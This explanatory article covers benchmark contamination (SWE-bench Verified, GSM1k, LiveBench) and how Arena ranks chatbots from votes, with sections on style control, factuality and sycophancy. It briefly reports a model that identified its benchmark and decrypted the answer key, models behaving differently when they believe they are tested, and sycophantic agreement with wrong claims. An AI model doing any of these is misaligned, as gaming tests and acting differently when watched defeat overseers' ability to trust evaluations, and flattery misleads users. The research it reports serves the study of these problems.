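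A small drop from GSM8K to GSM1k doesn't rule out narrow preparation, because the two tests are so similar that practising on problems of this kind would raise both scores. The result also doesn't show that the best models are unaffected on harder tests, where a remembered answer would help more.

### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI found such a case in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test of 500 tasks from public software projects. For each task, the model receives a description of a bug and the code from before it was fixed. It has to change the code so that it passes automated tests it can't see. OpenAI published this version of SWE-bench in August 2024 after engineers had reviewed the tasks, and it became a standard measure of coding ability.

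In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. OpenAI had used GPT-5 to question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each task for up to 15 turns, while a second model checked that GPT-5's questions did not give away too much. For some tasks, all three models could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description. Gemini could reproduce both when given only a task's identification number.

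OpenAI also had engineers audit 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed, out of 500 in the test. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82. Some checks required a particular function name that the description never mentioned. If nobody could solve the 82 flawed tasks fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

A model that has memorized the original repair has an advantage on these tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter, "edit_only", that the description did not specify, and GPT-5.2 recalled from the software's release notes roughly when its developers had added it. OpenAI did not estimate how much memorization raised the models' scores, but it concluded that further gains increasingly reflected exposure to the test.

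OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which it found much less contamination. It later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also broken.

### The price of each defence

Keeping test questions secret helps prevent leaks, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the questions. OpenAI could audit both coding tests because their tasks were public. FrontierMath's problems were mostly private, and about a year and a half passed before Epoch AI announced how many were faulty.

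Secret questions can also leak, because testing a company's model usually means sending the questions to its servers. Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that companies would train on GSM1k, but they held back some extra problems in case they did. They also promised to publish the test by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. Publication lets outsiders check the work, though by then the test is of little further use.

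A second defence is to keep replacing the questions. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) is a test built from recent mathematics contests, research papers, news articles and datasets. One task is to correct spelling mistakes inserted into new research abstracts, and another is to reorder the shuffled plot summary of a recent film. Each update replaces about a sixth of the 1,000 questions, and the new ones stay private for a month. LiveBench has kept growing, and *Position* (2026) collected results for 58 models on 21 of its datasets.

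The ranking of the models barely changed over the first two updates, with rank correlations above 0.997. But the average score fell by about 1.2 points, partly because White and colleagues prefer to replace the easiest tasks. A model that scores 60 in December may therefore be better than one that scored 60 in June. Comparing them properly requires running the older model on the new questions. White and colleagues limit the leaderboard to about 50 models to keep these reruns affordable.

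Testers can also rewrite old questions. A program can produce endless versions of the umbrella question with different numbers, so no model can have memorised them all. This takes little effort, but such programs cover only a small part of what a test might ask. Wu and colleagues' generator, for example, makes only arithmetic expressions. Rewording by hand or with a model allows more variety, but someone has to check that each new version is still correct and about as hard as the original.

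New questions of the same kind prevent memorising but do little to stop narrow preparation for a test. In the MuSR experiment, the models improved just as much on unseen questions. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a second test of the same skill alongside the main one and being suspicious of a gain on only one. Moritz Hardt's proposal to fine-tune every model on the same task data would also reduce the problem.

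### Models that recognise a test

Even a new, secret question can look like a test question. It is often complete and carefully worded, and it may specify the answer's format, while real users make typos, leave things out and change their minds.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which were which. Each model's score was how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

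This measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, but they may not consider the question unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that different measures of this ability in open models barely agree. Models can also believe they are in a test when they aren't, and the LessWrong post about Gemini 3 describes it as doing this often.

A model usually can't answer a mathematics problem just by recognising the test, but with web access it may be able to look up the answer. *LLM subverts evaluation* (2026) quotes a case from Anthropic in which Claude Opus 4.6 guessed which benchmark it was taking, then found and decrypted the answer key.

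Recognising a test matters more when the test measures behaviour, such as whether a model will deceive its user, because a model may behave well only when it believes someone is checking. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on one leading model's behaviour. The evaluator considered its own results unreliable because the model so often wrote that it was being tested.

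## How Arena turns votes into a ranking

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people began asking language models for things that have no answer key. If the owner of an umbrella shop wants a short notice for his window, many different notices would do, and it is very hard to write a program that picks the best one. Published tests also leak into training data, as SWE-bench Verified did.

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website that deals with both problems by having users write the prompts and judge the answers. Developers can't memorise the answer to a prompt that nobody has written yet, but they can still prepare for the kinds of prompts and answers that voters like.

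Researchers from Berkeley and several other universities, working as LMSYS, opened the site in April 2023. The launch announcement, *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng et al., 2023), listed three requirements for the ranking. It had to work without votes on every possible pair of models, place a new model after relatively few votes, and put all the models in a single order. In its first week, the site collected 4,700 valid votes on nine models, and LMSYS's own chatbot, Vicuna, came first. The project later became a company, LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena in January 2026.

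### One battle

Suppose the shopkeeper types his request for a window notice into Arena. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side as Model A and Model B. He can ask both for a shorter version before voting. He then votes for A or B, calls it a tie, or says both are bad, and only then sees the models' names. This is one battle, and the site picks two models again for the next.

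Users can also choose models by name, but according to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the names are hidden count towards the ranking. LMSYS also filtered out conversations that mentioned a model or its developer, since these could reveal which model was answering.

The site asks users to compare answers because they have no common standard for scoring them. One person might give a decent notice six out of ten and another might give it nine, but both can say which of two notices they would rather put in the window. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the main paper on the method, reports that the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. Conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most people voted after one answer from each model.

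### From Elo to Bradley–Terry

Arena's ratings predict how often one model beats another:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the two ratings. If they are equal, each model should win half of the battles. The higher-rated model should win 64% of battles with a lead of 100 points, 76% with a lead of 200, and 91% with a lead of 400.

The formula comes from the Elo system, which chess players have used for over 60 years. At first, LMSYS also used Elo's method of updating the ratings after every game:

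new R_A = R_A + K × (S − E)

S is the result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), E is the result the formula predicted, and K sets how far one battle can move a rating. Suppose two models, A and B, start at 1000, each wins one of two battles against the other, and K is 32. If A wins the first battle, it rises to 1016 and B falls to 984. Because B is now rated lower, its win in the second battle earns it slightly more, about 17.5 points, and it finishes ahead by about 1001.5 to 998.5. If the battles had happened in the opposite order, A would have finished ahead.

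In chess, it makes sense for recent games to count more because players improve and decline. Most language models stay the same after release, so there is no reason for their latest battle to count more than their first. As Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil point out in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (2024), a running score also never settles on a final value.

LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from that December, announced a switch to the Bradley–Terry model. This keeps the formula but calculates all the ratings at once from the full record of votes. A program looks for the ratings that make the recorded results most probable, which means maximising

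Σ log P(the winner of battle n beats the loser)

over all battles. The order of the votes no longer matters. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss, so a predicted 54% is really a share of the points. It could mean 44 wins, 20 ties and 36 losses in 100 battles.

The ranking hardly changed, because LMSYS had already been averaging Elo ratings over 1,000 random orders of the votes. But the new method requires each model to stay the same, so LMSYS began to rate different versions of commercial models separately. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 was rated 1201, surprisingly far above its June replacement at 1152. To check whether a change in voters or prompts explained the gap, LMSYS put the March version back on the site, where it still did well in 1,000 new votes.

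### An example with three models

Suppose model A wins 64 of 100 battles against B, and B wins 64 of 100 against C. When only two models are compared, the best-fitting rating gap is 400 × log₁₀(wins/losses), so each gap here is 400 × log₁₀(64/36), or about 100 points. If we set B at 1000, A gets 1100 and C gets 900. The formula then predicts that A would win 76% of its battles against C, although the two have never been compared directly. Arena needs such predictions because the 427 models in its text ranking form nearly 91,000 pairs.

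Now A and C meet 100 times, and A wins only 70. No three ratings fit all the results exactly, and the best fit is about 1083 for A, 1000 for B and 917 for C.

| Pair | Wins for the first model in 100 battles | Wins predicted by the fitted ratings |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 64 | 62 |
| B against C | 64 | 62 |
| A against C | 70 | 72 |

In the best fit, each model's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. For A, both totals are 134. A's worse-than-expected result against C also reduced its lead over B, although A and B had no further battles.

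### Margins of error

LMSYS first calculated confidence intervals with the bootstrap. This method draws as many votes as the record holds, at random and with repeats allowed, and then fits the ratings again. After many rounds, the middle 95% of a model's ratings form its interval. Chiang and colleagues later chose the sandwich estimator, a formula that gave narrower intervals on large samples and remains valid when the Bradley–Terry model is only an approximation.

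LMArena's *Arena-Rank* presents Arena's current program, which also calculates the confidence intervals directly. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a rating of 1124 with a variance of 10.85, so the margin of error is 1.96 × √10.85, or about 6.5 points either way. This margin accounts for chance in which battles took place, but not for any difference between Arena's voters and other people.

### Which models meet

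At launch, LMSYS favoured certain pairings based on how it expected the models to rank, then switched to choosing pairs at random. It later began to favour the pairs about which another vote would tell it most. Chiang and colleagues made the probability of choosing a pair proportional to

√(V/n) − √(V/(n + 1))

where n is the number of votes on the pair so far and V is the estimated variance of its result. This is how much one more vote should narrow the margin of error. If two pairs have the same variance but one has 100 votes and the other 400, the site should pick the first about eight times as often.

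In a simulation based on 213,576 real votes, this method needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates between pairs to a given precision, while random pairing needed 6,800. To estimate the ratings, it needed only slightly fewer votes than random pairing (16,400 rather than 17,200).

If the formula described voters perfectly, uneven pairing would affect only the margins of error. But if a model does unusually well against one rival, meeting that rival often will inflate its rating. Chiang and colleagues therefore weighted each vote by one divided by the probability of choosing that pair, so that all pairs count equally. *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (University of Michigan, 2025) reports that Bradley–Terry rankings were accurate only when models had equal numbers of comparisons, and could otherwise make a new model look too strong. Arena-Rank also reweights for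 models with few battles.

### Checking the voters and their prompts

To check the quality of the crowd's votes, Chiang and colleagues took 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and a weaker model, either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. They had Berkeley graduate students judge the answers without knowing which model had written them. The students checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

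The crowd agreed with individual experts on 73% to 83% of the battles, while the experts agreed with each other on 79% to 90%. Chiang and colleagues call this good agreement and attribute most of the difference to voters who missed factual errors.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because GPT-4-Turbo won most of the battles. Against Llama-2-13B, it won 81.2% of the time with the crowd and 89.4% with the first expert. Ignoring ties, two people who favoured it at those rates but otherwise voted independently would agree about 75% of the time. The crowd and this expert agreed 72.8% of the time. In the other three comparisons between the crowd and an expert, agreement exceeded the level expected by chance by about 5 to 12 percentage points.

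The crowd and the experts agreed on which model was better overall, so they would rank the two in the same order. But the crowd's votes made the gap look smaller. The crowd's win rate of 81.2% corresponds to a lead of about 250 points, while the two experts' judgements correspond to about 330 and 370. Careless votes presumably shrink gaps elsewhere in the ranking too, since random votes pull a win rate towards 50%.

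The prompts covered a wide range of topics. Chiang and colleagues used a program to group them by meaning and found 600 clusters, including poetry, coding and medicine, the largest of which held only 1% of the prompts. About 77% of the conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese. However, the team expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models, so the prompts may still differ from what people ask at work.

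Some topics also separated the models better than others. Chiang and colleagues took 30 prompts from each of several topic clusters and had a language model judge the answers of GPT-4 and Llama-2-70b. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations.

### The ranking in November 2026

Arena's (2026) text ranking of November 22, 2026, based on 9.2 million votes, puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tenth. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), the Chinese technology site IT之家's summary of the same week, also gives the margins of error and the results for web development, where the models build websites.

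| Ranking | First place | Tenth place | Gap | Expected share for first against tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1527 ± 10 | Claude Opus 4.7, 1501 ± 4 | 26 | 54% |
| Web development | Claude Fable 5.2, 1824 ± 16 | GPT-6.1 Sol, 1743 ± 9 | 81 | 61% |

For text, the calculation is 1 / (1 + 10^(−26/400)) = 0.537. If the two errors are independent, the margin on the gap is √(10² + 4²), or about 11 points, so the true gap is probably between 15 and 37 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 52% to 55%. Gemini 4 Carbon is almost certainly ahead of the tenth model, but few users would notice the difference in a handful of battles. Its 7-point lead over the second model, Gemini 4 Argon, is within the margin of error.

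Arena now also publishes a rank spread, the best and worst places a model could have. The best possible place is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above the model's own. Claude Opus 4.7 is in tenth place, and its interval ends at 1505. Only the top two models have intervals that start above that (at 1517 and 1515), so Claude Opus 4.7 could be as high as third.

With gaps this small, the choice among these models matters little for someone who wants everyday answers that people like, and price may matter more. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, is 46 points behind the leader, so the leader should win about 57% of their battles. Arena lists a median cost per task of $0.01 for MiMo-V2.6-Pro and $0.05 for Gemini 4 Carbon.

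These small gaps can hide large differences on harder prompts. Suppose voters have no preference on 80% of prompts, because both models handle them well, and the leader wins 70% of the battles on the rest. Its overall share is then 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 70% = 54%, the same as in the text ranking, but a user whose work consists of the harder fifth would see a much larger difference. Claude Fable 5.2 was eighth on Arena's text list in the same month that it led on HLE-Diamond's difficult questions.

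Arena ratings have no maximum, so small gaps between models don't mean that they have reached the top of the scale, as scores near 100% do on a fixed test. A new model that won 76% of its battles against today's leader would be rated about 200 points higher. But this could happen only if voters wrote prompts on which the new model was better and could tell that it was better.

The gaps in web development are about three times as large. Two models are well ahead of the others, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 1819 ± 11 just behind the leader and the third model at 1772 ± 9. One likely reason is that models still make visible mistakes when building websites, such as a menu that doesn't open. In January, 114 points separated first place from eighth on LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2026). By November, that gap had fallen to 70.

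The leader's ratings of 1824 in web development and 1527 in text can't be compared, because each ranking has its own scale. Arena's newer ranking of agents doesn't use these ratings.

### What the ratings assume

A rating gives each model a single strength, so it cannot represent a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, the best fit gives all three models the same rating and predicts 50% for every pair. Collecting more votes does not correct these predictions. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) notes that researchers have long observed such cycles in games.

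*Ranking Unraveled* (2024) looked for this problem in Arena's data. It considered sets of three models in which the first beat the second in most of their battles, and the second likewise beat the third. The Bradley–Terry ranking put the three in that order in 77% of cases, and Elo did so in 68%. Some of the failures are probably due to chance, since two closely matched models may have met only a few times. These percentages therefore don't measure how many real cycles there are. Still, a reader comparing two models should look at their direct battles as well as their ratings.

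The fit also combines votes from different times, which assumes that the voters and their prompts stay much the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested part of this assumption on 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It included only models that had not changed, and compared votes on the same pair of models over time. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17% over the period and rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. It also rose among returning voters, so the arrival of stricter new voters can't fully explain the increase.

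Yet in 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. This supports LMSYS's decision to ask users for comparisons. If the site had collected scores out of ten, old models would have seemed to get worse as users became harder to please.

The mix of prompts can still change the ranking. On prompts about software and IT, Arena's leading text model is one point ahead of the second, compared with seven points overall. Arena itself changed the mix in 2026. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site had begun turning a tenth of its ordinary chats with one chosen model into battles, and has counted these votes since May. The prompts in these battles tend to be longer and harder.

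These votes had two new biases. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the one they had been chatting with. Arena corrects for each bias by adding a term to the formula. If being on the left is worth b points, the chance that the left-hand model A wins becomes

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A − b)/400))

and the program estimates b together with the ratings. Style control, Arena's correction for the length and formatting of answers, works in much the same way.

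Finally, the ratings are only relative. Adding 100 points to every model's rating would leave all the predictions unchanged, so someone has to fix the scale by hand. For some time, Arena did this by setting one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114. Ten terrible models could have the same ratings as ten excellent ones, so a reader can't tell from a score of 1,527 how often a model's answers are correct or useful.

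Chen and colleagues' data show that relative and absolute judgements can diverge widely. They estimate that an average model from the battles of August 2024 would have scored 78% against one from May 2023, a lead of about 220 rating points. Yet users were about as dissatisfied as before, calling both answers bad in 19.4% of all battles in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024.

### Removing two votes

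Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes someone would have to delete to change which model ranks first. Trying every combination of votes would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes and refitted the ratings.

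In a set of 57,477 votes from the time of GPT-4, deleting two votes moved first place from one version of GPT-4-Turbo to another, GPT-4-1106-preview. Both deleted votes were losses for GPT-4-1106-preview against much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th.

Upsets like these affect the ratings most because the fit responds to the difference between the result and the prediction. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss pulls its rating down 19 times as hard as a win would push it up. A single misclick, or a vote from someone with unusual taste, can therefore affect the ratings more than many ordinary votes.

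| Data | Votes or games deleted to change first place | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Web development on Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| MT-bench, judged by experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

MT-bench has 80 carefully written questions, and Huang and colleagues suggest that these questions and its expert judges made its ranking more stable. But it compared only six models, so the top two may also have been further apart.

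Huang and colleagues chose the two votes whose removal would do the most damage to the ranking, and losing exactly those two by accident is extremely unlikely. Their result mainly shows that the two versions of GPT-4-Turbo were practically tied. Margins of error should reveal such ties, but they don't always. In some of the rankings Huang and colleagues examined, one model was the sole leader even after allowing for the margins, but lost that position when they deleted a small share of the votes. They recommend filtering out prompts that don't help distinguish between models, and asking voters how confident they are so that hesitant votes can count for less.

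## What voters reward besides correct answers

Arena counts votes on questions of taste and questions of fact in the same way. A shopkeeper choosing between two window notices can go by his own taste, because the notice is for his window. If he asks how much tax to charge on an umbrella, there is a right answer, but he may not be able to tell which response gives it. How far Arena's ratings reflect correctness therefore depends on what people ask and whether they notice mistakes.

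### Voters and their prompts

Arena has published more about its prompts than about its voters. Chen and colleagues counted 491,867 voter identifiers in the log for May 2023 to August 2024. The identifiers come from network addresses, so a person with two connections may be counted twice, and everyone in an office may be counted as one voter. The most active 1% cast 22% of the analysed votes. Voters found the site and chose to take part, so they aren't a random sample of any population. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a similar site run by the French government, warns that its ranking depends on the mix of prompts, on who uses the site and on self-selection.

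LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that about 26% of prompts from mid-2025 involved coding, 12% creative writing and 7% mathematics. Slightly more than half were in English. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted the same release of votes by topic and found that about 30% concerned software and AI, which suggests that developers are overrepresented. Over 1,000 prompts were simple greetings such as "hi there". Voters picked a winner in 79% of those battles, although the answers were often nearly the same. Another 205 prompts asked how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry".

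Arena limits the effect of such prompts by keeping only some copies of the most common ones, which removes about a tenth of all votes. Since September 2025, it has also dropped votes from people whose voting patterns look arbitrary. Arena classes about a third of prompts as hard, but only 5.5% qualified as expert-level when it introduced a separate ranking for such questions in November 2025.

### Why mistakes get past voters

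*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes a fact-check of 50 conversations that people had rated. Most were about recommendations, feelings or general questions. Only 12 answers made factual claims, but 9 of those contained at least one error. The errors were usually plausible, such as a number that was slightly off or an invented book by a real author. Two users chose the option with the most mistakes. One user who knew a lot about Italian comics kept testing the model until it made something up. The sample is small, but it illustrates that the people who can catch an error are mostly those who already know the answer.

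People who can't check an answer have to judge it by other signs. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators tended to treat dense answers with many references as good ones, whether or not the references were credible.

Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data and so has a commercial interest in the matter, makes the harshest version of this criticism. Its staff examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one battle, the voter chose an answer that wrongly described a 9-inch round cake pan as the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117.

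Voters clearly do make such mistakes, but the 52% is hard to believe as a general rate. It would mean they pick the better answer no more often than chance, yet in Chiang and colleagues' study the crowd usually agreed with graduate students who fact-checked the answers. Most of those battles were easy to judge, though, so agreement on close ones is probably lower.

### Style control

In 2024, users wondered why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high on Arena and Claude so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) tested whether length and formatting were responsible. The researchers added four terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

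P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability, and β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models. Each z measures how the two answers differ in one feature: length, headings, lists or bold text. Each γ is the estimated effect of that difference on the vote. For length, z starts as

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

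and the program then rescales it so that one unit is one standard deviation. Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional. Twenty extra tokens matter little when the answers have 500 and 520 tokens, but they double an answer of 20.

The program estimates model strengths and style effects together, then ranks the models by strength alone. The ranking therefore predicts which model would win if both answers had the same length and formatting. The program can separate strength from style because each model's answers vary in length. Suppose model A wins 54% of its battles against model B when its answers are one standard deviation longer, but only 48% when the lengths match. If A nearly always writes the longer answer, the ordinary ranking puts it about 28 points ahead of B, while the style-controlled ranking puts it about 14 points behind.

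| Feature | Effect (γ), all four features | Effect (γ), formatting only | Rating points, all four features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | not included | 43 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | 5 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.044 | 4 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | 3 |

The last column multiplies each effect by 400 / ln 10 to convert it into Arena's units. A length advantage of one standard deviation gives an answer a 56% chance of winning an otherwise even match. Controlling for length shrinks the formatting effects, because longer answers also tend to have more lists and bold text.

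With all four corrections, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th. A version of GPT-4o stayed first. On harder prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second place to joint first.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *RSI Arena* that style control has been the default view of Arena's ranking since May 2025. They had ten AI agents each train the same base model into an assistant, and visitors voted on the results in blind battles. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. NVIDIA's own version of the assistant led the best agent-trained one by 21 points, or by one point with style control.

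The agents then received the votes on their models and had three more days to train them. The agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lengthened its model's median answer from 61 to 508 tokens, and the model went from 207 points behind NVIDIA's version to 35 behind, even with style control. The longer answers may have been more useful, since 61 tokens is only a few sentences. Style control may also have corrected too little for such a large change in length.

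Tone also affects votes. Arena's *Sentiment Control* used a language model to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers won 64% of their battles against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones slightly more than half the time, probably because some users had asked the models to insult them. When Arena also corrected for tone and emojis, Grok 3 dropped in the rankings and the drier Claude 3.7 rose.

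### Is good form part of a good answer?

Eight steps are easier to follow in a numbered list than in one long paragraph, and an answer may be long because it is complete. If better models also write clearer and more complete answers, style control removes credit for part of what makes them better. LMSYS acknowledged this problem and gave the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps could make an answer both longer and better.

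*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) examined 137,293 French-language votes from compar:IA for signs that voters reward qualities other than correctness. On that site's live ranking in July 2026, turning style control on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Many people would find the new order more believable because it matches what they already thought, but that match isn't evidence that the order is more accurate.

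A better way to check style control is to see whether it brings the ranking closer to results on tests that don't depend on votes. Zilinskas and colleagues compared three versions of the ranking with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after correcting for formatting, and 0.64 after also correcting for length and language. Correcting for formatting also lowered the correlation with each of the six other benchmarks they used. None of these drops was statistically significant, and the main comparison did not include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium. Still, if style control removed only bias, the correlations should have risen somewhat.

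Zilinskas and colleagues also found that bold text was less strongly associated with winning in longer conversations. A one-standard-deviation increase in bold text went with 16% higher odds of winning when people voted after a single answer, but only 3% higher odds in longer conversations. People who keep talking to a model may look past the formatting, or they may ask for different things. Separating bias from quality would require showing voters the same content in different layouts. Until then, Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings.

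Arena accepts much of the objection. When it announced a new factuality ranking in July 2026, the company wrote that rewarding style is not wrong, because a chat model has to communicate well. It worries more that an attractive answer can hide errors. Style control deals with this indirectly, by discounting features that may distract voters. With the new ranking, Arena looks for the errors directly.

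### The factuality ranking

Arena draws a random sample of battles and splits each answer into individual claims. It keeps only the claims that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check online, such as "The current president of the US is 82 years old" but not "The current president is doing a good job." AI agents then search the web for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true. Arena adjusts these probabilities using a set of claims whose truth it has already established.

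The next step turns the two answers' average probabilities, p_A and p_B, into a soft vote:

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−(p_A − p_B)/T))

A soft vote can take any value between 0 and 1, so a narrow advantage counts for less than a wide one. Arena chooses the constant T so that soft votes vary as much as human votes do. If the claims in answer A have an average probability of 0.95, those in answer B average 0.80, and T is 0.2, the soft vote is 0.68, which counts as 68% of a win for A.

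Finally, the program looks for one set of ratings that fits both kinds of vote, by minimising

(1 − w) × (misfit to human votes) + w × (misfit to factuality votes)

plus a small penalty that keeps the ratings stable. The default weight w is 25%. Suppose there are only two models, and A wins 60% of the human votes but only 40% of the factuality votes. If each misfit is an average over its battles, the combined share is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%, and A's lead falls from 70 points to 35.

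If neither answer makes a checkable claim, as with two poems, the battle counts only towards the human-vote part. If only one does, that answer ties when its claims are true on the whole and loses when they are false. A model that makes no claims can therefore never lose on factuality, and Arena relies on human votes to lower the ranking of a model that is useless. Averaging also favours caution, because an answer whose only claim is true beats one with eighteen true claims out of twenty, even if the user needed all eighteen. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) gives this kind of case as a reason not to raise the weight of factuality to 100%.

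The company has checked over 2 million claims, including more than 1.3 million from about 130,000 text battles. Answers in the text arena averaged five claims, and the agents judged 87% of the claims true. Accuracy was lowest on legal and government questions. If every claim were equally likely to be false, independently of the others, about half of five-claim answers would contain no errors (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). Errors probably cluster, so the real share of error-free answers should be higher, but voters would still see false claims regularly.

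Human preference and factuality had only a weak positive correlation. As the weight on factuality rises, most of the models voters like best lose points. OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models hold steady or gain, Claude and Gemini models hold steady or lose, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fall sharply.

The correlation is positive, so voters slightly favour accurate models, if anything, rather than rewarding falsehood. The fall of the top models is also what we should expect when two measures are only weakly related, because a model that is exceptional on one will usually be closer to average on the other. Still, the weak correlation means that a high rating from voters is little guarantee of accuracy.

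The checkers are AI models, and they can be wrong. Arena argues that models are increasingly better than people at checking facts, which is plausible when the alternative is a voter who doesn't check at all. But the company defines a claim as true if credible online sources support it, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* found "zombie statistics", false figures that even reputable reference works repeat. An agent that searches the web could easily accept one of those. Arena also calls its checking very pedantic, and an average counts a wrong publication year as heavily as a wrong dose of medicine, though the wrong dose could do far more harm. For now, readers have to switch on the factuality ranking, and style control is still the default.

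### Agreement and flattery

An answer can also please people by agreeing with them. Researchers call this sycophancy when the user's claim is wrong or needs qualifying. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how often voters favour sycophantic answers. They had a language model rate answers on a seven-point scale, from strongly challenging the user's claim to explicitly endorsing it. A similar grading procedure matched the majority of human judges on 92% of 299 examples.

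In 12,759 Chatbot Arena battles where the user had made a claim, the winner was more agreeable than the loser 28.4% of the time, less agreeable 19.8% of the time, and equally agreeable 51.8% of the time. The gap of 8.6 percentage points between the first two figures is modest, and some of it is justified, because a model should agree with a user who is right. For correct factual claims, the gap was 14.2 points.

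The gap was largest, at 23.4 points, for moral and personal claims that the grader considered wrong, such as a user's insistence that he was right to humiliate a colleague. In Community Alignment, a dataset built to study differences in values, with annotators recruited in five countries, the gap for such claims was slightly negative. People therefore do not always prefer agreement, and Arena's way of collecting votes may encourage that preference, because visitors who have just defended their own behaviour are voting on answers about themselves, which most people judge badly.

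Experiments that vary agreeableness directly show cause and effect more clearly, though their results differ. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated sycophantic answers 9% higher in quality than less flattering ones. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

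But in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants slightly disliked a chatbot that was more sycophantic than the ordinary version. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, offer a way to reconcile these results. They compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: an ordinary one with no added instructions, two told to be sycophantic to different degrees, and an "objective" one told to put accuracy first while staying respectful. After a simulated user argued for a wrong answer, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the most sycophantic one 8.7%.

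About 400 people then discussed politics with one of the four versions or used it to improve their emails. They rated the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. They rated the sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one. The final emails were about equally good in all four groups, so the objective version's lower ratings did not come from worse emails. Ordinary models may already be about as agreeable as people want, so a developer would gain little approval by adding flattery but could lose some by removing it.

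### What a preference is evidence of

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) conclude in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that preference rankings measure how well answers persuade typical users with typical questions. Surge AI compares Arena to choosing a doctor by asking passers-by whom they liked after listening for two seconds.

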